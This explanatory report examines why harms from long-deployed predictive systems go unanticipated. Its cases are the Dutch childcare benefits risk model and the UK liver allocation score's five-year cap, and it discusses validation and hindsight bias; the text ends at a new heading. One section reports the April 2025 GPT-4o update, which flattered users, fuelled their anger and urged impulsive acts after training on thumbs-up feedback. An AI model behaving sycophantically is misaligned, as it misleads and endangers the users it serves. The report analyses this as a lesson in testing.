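# Unexpected harms from long-deployed, high-stakes machine learning systems, and why they are hard to anticipate

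## How predictive systems are built, tested and put into use

A predictive system is software that uses patterns in the records of earlier people to estimate something unknown about a person, such as the chance of a dangerous infection or a missed loan payment. Machine learning is a family of methods for finding such patterns automatically. Hospitals use the estimates to choose whom to treat first, employers to choose whom to interview, and public agencies to choose whom to investigate. Some of these systems did serious harm for years before anyone outside noticed, even though their developers had tested them. Good predictions do not guarantee good results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that some systems fail to improve people's health, schooling or job prospects even when the model fits its training data well.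 Understanding how tests miss harm requires knowing what they measure and what happens before and after testing.

### From past records to a decision

Developers start by choosing a target, the measurable outcome that the model will learn to predict. The target stands in for an intended quantity, which is what the decision-makers care about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a college that wants to admit students who will succeed. Success isn't recorded directly in any database, so the college trains a model to predict each applicant's grade average at the end of the first year. The grade average is the target, and success, however the college defines it, is the intended quantity. The routine tests described below all compare the model's predictions with the target. They don't test whether the target is a good stand-in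 for the intended quantity, which someone has to think to check separately.

Developers then gather past cases for which they have both the inputs (age, blood tests, income) and the outcome. A program adjusts the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrate this with a spam filter. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, the program identifies which features go with each label, and the finished filter uses those patterns to classify unlabelled e-mails.

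A model can match its training records by fitting accidents of the sample. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it happens when a model has many inputs and few cases. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on scores in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They took the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days, and fitted a simple model to predict death from four clinical variables and ten variables of random noise. Fitted to all the patients, the model scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then refitted it on random samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and scored each version on the same patients it was fitted to. On small samples, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were much too high on average. On very large samples, the overestimate almost disappeared.

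To catch overfitting, developers usually hold back some records. They train on one part of the data, use a second part to choose between versions of the model, and use the last part only once, for the final score. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, stress using the last part only once, because a test set that developers have already consulted no longer shows how the model does on unseen cases. Held-out records can't show much about how the model would do at another hospital or in another decade, since they come from the same source as the training records. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that relying on held-out accuracy means assuming that the data in use will look like the training data, which often fails to hold outside research.

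External validation is the more demanding test. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, define it as evaluating a model in a different but relevant dataset that played no part in development. Evaluators leave the model unchanged and check its predictions on, say, patients from another country or a later year. Many developers skip this step. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a systematic review of AI that predicts sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, found that only 15 of 45 studies put their main model through a strict test on a later period, at another centre or by independent investigators. Because performance varies with place and time, Collins and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model "always valid", and that it is misleading to call one "validated" because somebody ran a validation study.

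Most models output a probability, but a hospital ward or benefits office has to make a yes-or-no decision. Someone therefore sets a threshold for acting, which implies a judgement about which mistakes are worse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that acting on every probability above *t* means treating the harm of a needless intervention as *t*/(1 − *t*) times the benefit of a needed one. At a threshold of 10%, doctors accept up to nine needless operations for each necessary one. At 40%, they accept up to three for every two necessary ones. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold must be chosen on medical grounds and cannot be derived from a statistical formula.

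A system's output first affects decisions when the system is put into use. The output may appear as an alert to a nurse or a ranked list for a caseworker, or the system may reject an application without human review. Liu and colleagues argue that the prediction then works as a policy, because it changes how an institution treats people, and that its effect depends on what staff do with it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends that they first ask of any AI tool which decision it changes. Many organisations buy a model because they can't build one, and the vendor's test figures usually describe a different population or setting from the buyer's.

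Monitoring is the last stage and continues for as long as the system runs. Staff compare predictions with what later happened, and watch for changes in the inputs or in the number of alerts. The comparison can be slow, since a model that predicts survival over five years can't be fully checked until five years after launch. It can also mislead, because people act on the predictions and so change the outcomes (researchers call this performative prediction).

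### What the test measures mean

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a dangerous infection, and uses a system that raises an alert when its estimate passes the threshold. The system's sensitivity, the share of infected patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of uninfected patients it does not flag, is 90%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
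| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system finds 40 of the 50 ill patients, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Most alerts are wrong even though the system detects 80% of ill patients and correctly raises no alert for 90% of healthy ones. This is because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

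The result moves with the number of ill people. Put the same system on a ward where 200 in 1,000 are ill and it gives 160 correct alerts against 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 67%. Where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, it gives 8 correct alerts against 99 false ones, and the figure drops to about 7%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people who are ill.

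Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system sorts correctly, is misleading here. The system in the table gets 895 of 1,000 right, while a system that never raised an alert would get 950 right and help nobody. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, describes the same problem for any rare condition.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but the most widely quoted measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, it doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are all far too high or all far too low. Van Calster and colleagues note that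 dividing every probability by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged. A patient whose true risk is 60% would then be given a risk of 0.6%, which is too low for a doctor to act on.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom the model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should turn out to be ill. A model may rank patients well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Riley and colleagues expect some miscalibration whenever a model is used on new data, and more when the new data differ more from the original data. Even so, only nine of the 45 studies in *Before Sepsis Strikes* included an explicit calibration analysis.

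Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC properly measures how well a model ranks cases, even when the event is rare. They disagree with researchers who call it misleading for rare events because a model can have a high AUROC and still produce many false alarms. In their view, the mistake is to use AUROC to judge whether the alerts will be worth having. They add that no AUROC value shows a model is useful, and that even good discrimination and calibration together don't show that anyone should use it, because that decision also requires an estimate of how much harm each kind of error does.

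### What counts as high-stakes and long-deployed

The stakes depend on how a system is used. Tan and colleagues give the example of a slightly inaccurate program that scores essays. Its errors hardly matter on ungraded homework, but in a national exam they can deprive a student of a university place. A system is high-stakes when its output substantially influences decisions that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, livelihood, family or access to essential services.

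Lawmakers draw similar lines. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley, the "high-risk" class in the European Union's AI Act includes systems for employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance. The US government's personnel office, OPM, applies a two-part test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*: the output must be a principal basis for a decision, and the decision must significantly affect someone's interests. A system with human oversight can still meet this test, but it generally doesn't if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. The test is sensible for a regulator but too narrow for a study of harm, since a score that is only one consideration among several can still change the outcome of many decisions.

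The European Commission divides an AI system's life into a building phase and a use phase. "Long-deployed" has no legal definition, but here it means that the use phase has outlasted any trial and become routine, which usually takes years. By then, many decisions have been made with the system, the people it is applied to may have changed, and staff have formed habits around it. The model itself may not have changed. The Commission's definition of AI treats learning during use as optional, and many models keep the weights they had on the first day of use until someone refits them.

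### Why simple scores belong here too

Many of the most consequential systems are simple. Logistic regression, a statistical technique older than the current wave of AI, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, a calculation a person could do on paper. People choose the target and the records, but a fitting procedure sets the weights and so supplies the rule, as it does in a neural network. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a college admits everyone above a certain test score who also has one extracurricular activity. People wrote that rule and can be asked why they chose it.

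European officials have disagreed about whether logistic regression, which lenders widely use for credit scoring, counts as AI. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over the method had delayed the EU's guidelines on the definition. The published guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and name linear and logistic regression among the methods. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, interprets this exclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* to mean that the law still covers regression used for any purpose other than optimisation.

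Whether a system is a regression or a neural network matters little for the study of harm. Either can have the wrong target, and either can feed a decision through a threshold that somebody chose. Riley and colleagues prescribe the same minimum steps of external validation for both. More complex models aren't reliably more accurate, either. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, essentially equal machine learning across a range of tasks. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) drew on more than 200 incidents from a public database and found that the risk of harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. The database relies on press reports, as Hoffmann acknowledges, so it can't show how common each kind of harm is, but it does show that single-purpose systems cause many harms.

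### "Distributional" and "emergent"

In statistics, a distribution is the pattern of cases in a dataset, such as how many people are old, how many are ill, and how often the two go together. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model processes in use. For example, someone who times the drive to a new job in August gets an estimate that is correct for that month, but they will be late if they rely on it in September, when the schools reopen.

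Economists use the term "distributional effects" for who gains and who loses from a change. Uneven harm falls on some groups more than others, and an average can hide it. Suppose a bus company drops one stop, which saves 95 of every 100 passengers three minutes and delays the other five by half an hour. The average journey is more than a minute shorter, so a report that gave only the average would show an improvement.

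Distribution shift can harm some groups more than others, but uneven harm also occurs without it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and adding photographs of women to the training data reduces the problem. The other has a hiring model that rates women lower than men, and adding records of women changes nothing. That model was trained to predict the ratings people had given past candidates. Those ratings were prejudiced against women, and the added records carried the same prejudice.

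Emergent harm comes from the interaction of systems, users and institutions, so no test of a single part will reveal it. For example, a couple might share an electric blanket with a separate control for each side, not knowing that the controls have been swapped. When one person feels cold and turns the heat up, the other gets warmer and turns it down, which makes the first person colder still. The blanket and both controls work, and both people are behaving sensibly. Hoffmann's "integration harm" is a similar concept, in which a system that functions as intended does damage because of the setting where it is used. Emergent harm is somewhat broader, since it also includes harm from interactions between two or more systems, and cases where a tool's faults and its users' habits make each other worse.

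## What it means to say that a harm was not anticipated

An institution whose system has caused harm often says that nobody anticipated it. That can mean three things. A harm is unforeseeable if nobody could have worked it out from what people knew at launch. It is overlooked if somebody could have found it with the data and methods of the day, but nobody looked. It is unheeded if somebody foresaw it, but the people in charge went ahead anyway.

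Calling a harm unforeseeable, overlooked or ignored requires different evidence in each case. A single warning dated before the harm refutes the claim that it was unforeseeable, but that claim is almost impossible to prove, because the proof would have to cover every inquiry that anyone might reasonably have made. To show that people overlooked a harm, an investigator has to identify a check that was feasible at the time and would have exposed it. To show that they ignored a warning, the investigator needs a document proving that it reached someone with the power to act. The remedies also differ. More testing catches overlooked harms, but it does little where the testers already knew of the harm and had no power to stop the launch. The only defences against unforeseeable harms are to monitor the system in use and to be able to withdraw it quickly.

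It also matters who failed to anticipate the harm. Developers know what the system is trained to predict and which inputs it uses, but they may never meet any of the people it scores. Operators see only their own decisions, so an employer that buys hiring software doesn't learn whom the same software rejects elsewhere. Regulators depend largely on what operators tell them. The people affected know what happened to them, often before anyone else does, but they can't easily tell whether it is happening to others or whether a model was involved. A harm can therefore surprise a government ministry even after families have complained about it for years.

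### Merton's five sources

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of why people fail to foresee what their actions will do. He separated "unanticipated" from "undesirable", since some surprises are welcome, and named five sources of unanticipated consequences.

One reason people fail to anticipate a harm is ignorance. Some consequences depend on so many small circumstances that nobody could calculate them. Others could be predicted with enough time and effort, but Merton pointed out that people who spent all their time on prediction would have none left for acting. Whether a harm missed through ignorance was unforeseeable or merely overlooked therefore depends on how much work it would have taken to predict.

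Error is another reason people fail to anticipate harms. Merton singled out the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again, without noticing that circumstances have changed. A hospital makes this mistake when it trusts a model because the model did well at another hospital.

Merton called his next source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the intended result so badly that they don't consider what else the action will bring about. Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose demand for hard work and thrift produced wealth, which undermined the thrift. In both cases someone else may see the consequence, so these two sources also help explain why warnings go unheeded.

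The last is prediction itself. Marx forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer. According to Merton, the forecast helped spur workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. Merton's account is an early description of performative prediction.

### Why past harms look obvious

Anyone sorting past harms in this way already knows how things turned out, and that knowledge distorts the sorting. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this distortion in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal later reprinted (Fischhoff, 2003). In Experiment 1, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing about the ending. Each of the other four groups read that a different one of the four outcomes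 had really happened, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Among the English-speaking students, the estimated chance of a British victory was 34% for those who had read no ending and 57% for those who had read that the British won. Reports of unlikely outcomes raised estimates the most.

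Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read no ending rated it at 4.3. Similarly, after a disaster, an old memo that pointed towards it can seem important even if ten others, now dismissed as irrelevant, pointed elsewhere.

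Fischhoff then tested whether people can set the outcome aside. He asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing it, but knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. In the last experiment, 94 students guessed the estimates of other students who did not know the outcome. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. Members of an official inquiry have much the same task, since they know about the harm and must judge what other people could have foreseen.

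His preferred explanation is that people fit an outcome into everything else they know as soon as they hear of it, without noticing. He also suggests that they may reason backwards from the result, like someone who solves a maze from the exit and doesn't see where a person starting at the entrance would get lost.

Some of the rise may be legitimate. A student who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about how such wars go, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can say what the correct probability was for a one-off event. The atlas entry for the paper, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failures, one of them from 2025. The successful replication, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment that matters most for inquiries, in which people try to ignore the outcome. The experiments are a reason to distrust the feeling that a harm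 was obvious, but they don't show how much to discount it.

Since telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped, a better safeguard is to use records made before the outcome was known, such as dated warnings, minutes of the meetings that discussed them, and the test results available at launch. For the score that ranks patients for donor livers in the UK, one such record is a patient's warning from 2015.

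Records can mislead too, because an investigator who searches an archive for warnings will find the one that came true and won't count those that did not. How much attention a warning deserved depends on how often such warnings turn out to be right. A fair investigator therefore also collects the other warnings the institution received at the time and its response to each.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

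The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for registered childcare. Its benefits service, then part of the tax authority, pays the money in advance and may later demand it back. Over several years the service wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and reclaimed sums they could not pay. Tens of thousands of parents were accused of fraud (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The courts removed 3,104 children from affected families (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024), though nobody has established how many of those removals the debts caused. Amnesty International titled its 2021 report on the affair *Xenophobic Machines*.

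The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how the risk model worked. Staff built it in 2013 from past applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. From April 2013 to November 2019, they ran it every month on pending applications for rent and childcare benefit, giving each a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for, without knowing the scores or the reasons for them. A new applicant might wait months for the first payment during the review. The model predicted errors in applications, not fraud, and it never decided on a benefit by itself.

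One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. Staff had included it because a gang had recently registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names, and because, in the staff's experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. Applicants with a second nationality besides Dutch counted as Dutch, so press reports that dual nationality was a risk factor don't match how the model worked. Staff did, however, look up second nationalities in some fraud investigations. As the model took in more correct applications from foreigners, the input lost its predictive value, and staff dropped it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019.

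In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality in this way for childcare benefit had been unlawful and discriminatory (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). A second input, the age of a person's citizen service number, turned out to carry similar information. According to the model's documentation, this input was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. The ministry drew parliament's attention to the link with nationality only in April 2022, in a further letter (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

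People had raised doubts much earlier. In 2013, the year of the launch, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality input. After hearing the service's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. This account comes from the ministry's 2021 letter, so the wording is second-hand. According to the tax publisher Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A day-care centre in Almere complained that half of its parents had lost their benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin.

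The data protection authority received a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select these applicants for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits service admitted that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

Other warnings concerned the harsh enforcement rather than the model. In March 2017 an internal adviser at the tax authority recommended compensating parents whose benefits the service had stopped in a group case known as CAF 11. The authority did not follow the advice, according to the record of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The national ombudsman also concluded that year that the service's approach was disproportionately harsh.

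Staff evaluated the model's technical performance, the manual reviews and the yield, but the ministry concedes that until late 2019 nobody looked properly at the model's output as a whole. For its 2022 letter, the ministry compared the people whom officials had reviewed with everyone who received the benefits. Among about 79,000 people reviewed between 2014 and 2019, single people, low earners and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Some of this is to be expected, because low earners receive the largest benefits, and the comparison alone does not prove discrimination. But the service could have made the comparison years earlier, from records it already held, and found a pattern that needed explaining.

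It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the model and how much from the recovery rules. Until the end of 2019 officials applied the law strictly, and could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because a document was missing or a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (NL Times, 2024) reports a parliamentary committee's finding that people lost an entire allowance over a typo in a child's date of birth. A model that finds mistakes does little damage if officials respond with a phone call, but under the Dutch rules a small mistake could ruin the families it flagged.

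The benefits service tried to isolate the model's effect in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study whose design and results two outside professors checked. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications for review, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit, and officials had cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. Staff took a sample of these files and compared them with files that had come up for review in other ways. The comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. For childcare benefit, it consisted of parents whom the service had checked because they received large sums:

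| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Person entered in a fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
| Official ordered a manual check of every later change | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Person since recognised as a victim of the affair | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The service found no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them. The nearly equal numbers of recognised victims suggest that the strict rules harmed people regardless of how their files reached an official.

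These figures don't rule out that the model contributed to the harm, though. The service deliberately chose equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits for each sample, so we can't use the table to work out how often each route led to harm. The service also didn't examine whether the model had been right to select these people, or whether the decisions were lawful. A person's expected loss is roughly the chance of a review multiplied by the loss from a review. The strict rules made that loss large, and the model shifted losses towards people who were single, poor or foreign by making them more likely to be reviewed. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it selected, or just under 7%, are recognised victims, but some of them would have faced a review anyway, so we can't attribute all of these cases to the model.

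*Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law"), the 2024 report of the Tweede Kamer's committee, blamed all three branches of the state. In terms of the three claims, the uneven selection was an overlooked harm, while the use of nationality and the ruinous recoveries were unheeded ones. Hindsight can still exaggerate how much people knew. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman foresaw possible discrimination but not that families would be bankrupted, and the clear warnings about harshness date from 2017. There may have been earlier warnings, since the service kept no record of how it trained the model before March 2016 and the ministry could not guarantee that it had found every relevant document.

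### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and started to withdraw it four days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, as OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for this tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests.

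OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

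OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which run a model on prepared questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, a trial that compares two versions in live use, and they seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some experienced staff who talked to the model reported that it felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

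The company had favourable results from automated tests and a user trial, but a few of its testers were uneasy. It launched because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In *2nd May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns.

On that reading the harm was unheeded, but the evidence for this is thin. A week after the launch, when it knew the outcome, OpenAI wrote that its testers had been "hinting at something important". Fischhoff's students similarly found new meaning in the British officers' caution once they knew the outcome. The testers' phrase "slightly off" could have referred to many things. To judge how seriously OpenAI should have taken it, we would need to know how often testers had said the same about updates that caused no trouble,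 and the company's account does not include that number.

There is better evidence that OpenAI overlooked the harm, and it doesn't depend on hindsight. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned any of this into a test that an update had to pass before launch. The user trial could not replace such a test, because people tend to approve of flattery and a more flattering model can score better.

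### How long discovery took

OpenAI's staff could see within two days of the full rollout that something was wrong with the model, partly because users read its answers directly and could complain about them. A Dutch parent saw only their own case, and even the official reviewing it did not know why it had been selected.

The table below compares the delays in these two cases with those for two medical systems, the UK's liver score and the sepsis-warning model that the software company Epic sells to American hospitals. The discovery date is when somebody first published substantial evidence of the problem, which may be long after the first private warning. The table includes only harms that somebody eventually found, so it probably understates how long such problems last.

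| System | In use from | Published discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits risk model | April 2013 | July 2020 | 7 years 3 months |
| UK liver score | 2018 | 2023 | about 5 years |
| Epic's sepsis model | 2018 or earlier | June 2021 | at least 2½ years |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 days |

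## Systems that predict the wrong quantity

The UK had used its liver allocation score for about five years before anyone published substantial evidence against it. Its designers had compared it with three other ways of allocating livers before launch, and a committee monitored it afterwards. Neither the comparison nor the monitoring revealed the main fault, which was that the score was designed to predict the wrong quantity.

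The error that matters to the people who use a model has two parts:

prediction − intended quantity = (prediction − target) + (target − intended quantity)

Accuracy tests measure only the first part of the error, because they compare predictions with recorded targets. Suppose a college's model predicts first-year grades perfectly, but many students with good grades drop out in the second year. The model would get the same test results if all those students had stayed and graduated, because the test doesn't include graduation. More data or a better model shrinks only the first part. External validation at another college doesn't help either if it also compares predictions with first-year grades.

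To find the gap between the target and the intended quantity, someone has to measure the intended quantity for at least some people or work out on paper how the two differ. Measuring how long liver patients live in total would have taken decades, while working out the effect of the target on paper takes a few minutes.

### How the liver score works

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the score in March 2018. Until then, a donor's liver went first to the local transplant centre, which gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Now a computer ranks individual adult patients across the country, and staff offer the liver to the person at the top. The ranking applies to most livers from brain-dead donors, after the most urgent patients have been considered. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

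A public summary, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives two aims: more years of life gained from transplanted livers, and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The calculation appears in a set of slides for hospital staff, NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to draw two survival curves, which show the chance that the patient is still alive after each day of the next five years. One curve assumes that the patient receives this liver, and the other that they receive none. The area under a curve is the average number of days that such a patient would live within the five years. The difference between the two areas is the Transplant Benefit Score:

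score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant, both counted over five years only

The UK's liver allocation scheme predicts how much of the next five years a patient would live, but its first aim concerns years of life without any limit. A patient who would live for six years after a transplant and one who would live for forty therefore both count as living 1,826 days, which is five years. People easily confuse the two quantities. For example, a medical review, *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, describes the UK as ranking patients by "net life years gained", which is the intended quantity rather than the predicted one.

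The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods, according to a statement that Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Their essay argues that a difficulty of this kind almost always gets in the way of measuring what decision-makers really want.

### What the five-year limit does to younger patients

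In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh published benefit scores they had calculated for patients of the city's transplant unit. They combined synthetic data with the ages and blood tests of 1,808 people ill enough to qualify for a transplant. The older and younger patients had very different benefit scores, although they were equally ill, with a median of 56 in both groups on UKELD, the British scale of liver disease severity.

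| Median, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted survival without one | 263 | 861 |
| First row minus second | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median score the researchers reported | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of the differences is not exactly the difference between the medians. The older group scores 624 days higher on the third row, and 598 of those days come from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant adds only 26 days because the limit leaves it little room to vary. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2023/2024* reports 83% five-year survival among adults who had a planned transplant, so most recipients of any age reach the limit. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, a score meant to combine need with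 benefit therefore measures mostly need.

A hypothetical example shows what the limit leaves out. Suppose a 65-year-old would live one more year without a transplant and 12 with one, while a 30-year-old would live three more years without one and 35 with one.

| Years gained, counting only the first | 65-year-old | 30-year-old | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 2 | 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 9 | 7 | 65-year-old |
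| 20 years | 11 | 17 | 30-year-old |
| No limit | 11 | 32 | 30-year-old |

With these numbers, the younger patient would come first only if the limit were longer than 14 years, so doubling the follow-up to ten years would not help them. Removing the limit would not always favour younger patients either. If the 30-year-old's disease were likely to return and kill them ten years after the operation, their gain would be seven years and the 65-year-old would still come first.

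In the Edinburgh calculations, some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to reach such a score. The researchers noted that neither the American system nor Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, gave priority by age. Their results are modelled scores for one unit's patients, so they show how the formula scores patients but don't measure how many died because of it.

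The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients widened under the scheme, as the formula would suggest. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to Personnel Today. By August 2023 the gap was 156 days, BBC News reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. People who can safely wait should wait longer in any system that puts urgent cases first, so a longer wait doesn't prove unfairness. It is more troubling if younger patients can never get priority, and Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that those under 45 could not score high enough for it however ill they were.

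The newspaper's investigation, published in November 2023, centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who learned of the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and she couldn't appeal. Health service staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand how it worked. She then found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. By changing the inputs, she saw how strongly the score depended on age, without needing to understand the statistics.

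### The warning and the simulations

A patient group had pointed out the problem during the official consultation in 2015, three years before the launch. It wrote that the five-year cap "diminishes the benefits for younger patients", because it left out most of the years of life they stood to gain. It added that young adults would have to compete with all other adults, and that a long wait could deprive them of a career or a family.

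This warning is less open to hindsight bias than most, because it specified the cause of the harm, who would suffer and why. A reader in 2015 could have checked it with the arithmetic in the table of invented lifespans. In the terms used earlier, the harm was unheeded, though it is less clear why. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect was, and report that a 2024 paper about the algorithm still discussed the five-year cap without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

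The developers also had a hint in their own results. They had simulated four ways of allocating livers, using the 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013 and the livers of 629 donors. "Need" gave each liver to the patient with the shortest predicted survival without a transplant, and "utility" to the one with the longest predicted survival after it. The NHS Blood and Transplant slides give these results:

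| Way of allocating livers | Died, or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| The existing regional system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit (the score adopted) | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit prevented no more deaths or removals from the waiting list than ranking by need, and it added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4%. Ranking by need alone achieved 606 of the 681 patient-years that the benefit score gained over the existing system. If the post-transplant half of the score had been identifying people with decades to gain, it should have made a larger difference.

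The simulation could hardly have shown those decades anyway. Its best total works out at about 4.1 years per patient, which is far too low if it followed transplant recipients until they died. The developers had almost certainly compared the rival schemes over the same few years that the score itself counts. That limit favours a score with the same limit, however many patients the simulation includes. The slides also give totals for the whole list, with no breakdown by age, so even a large shift of livers from younger to older patients would not have shown up in them.

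### Why patients with liver cancer rarely got livers

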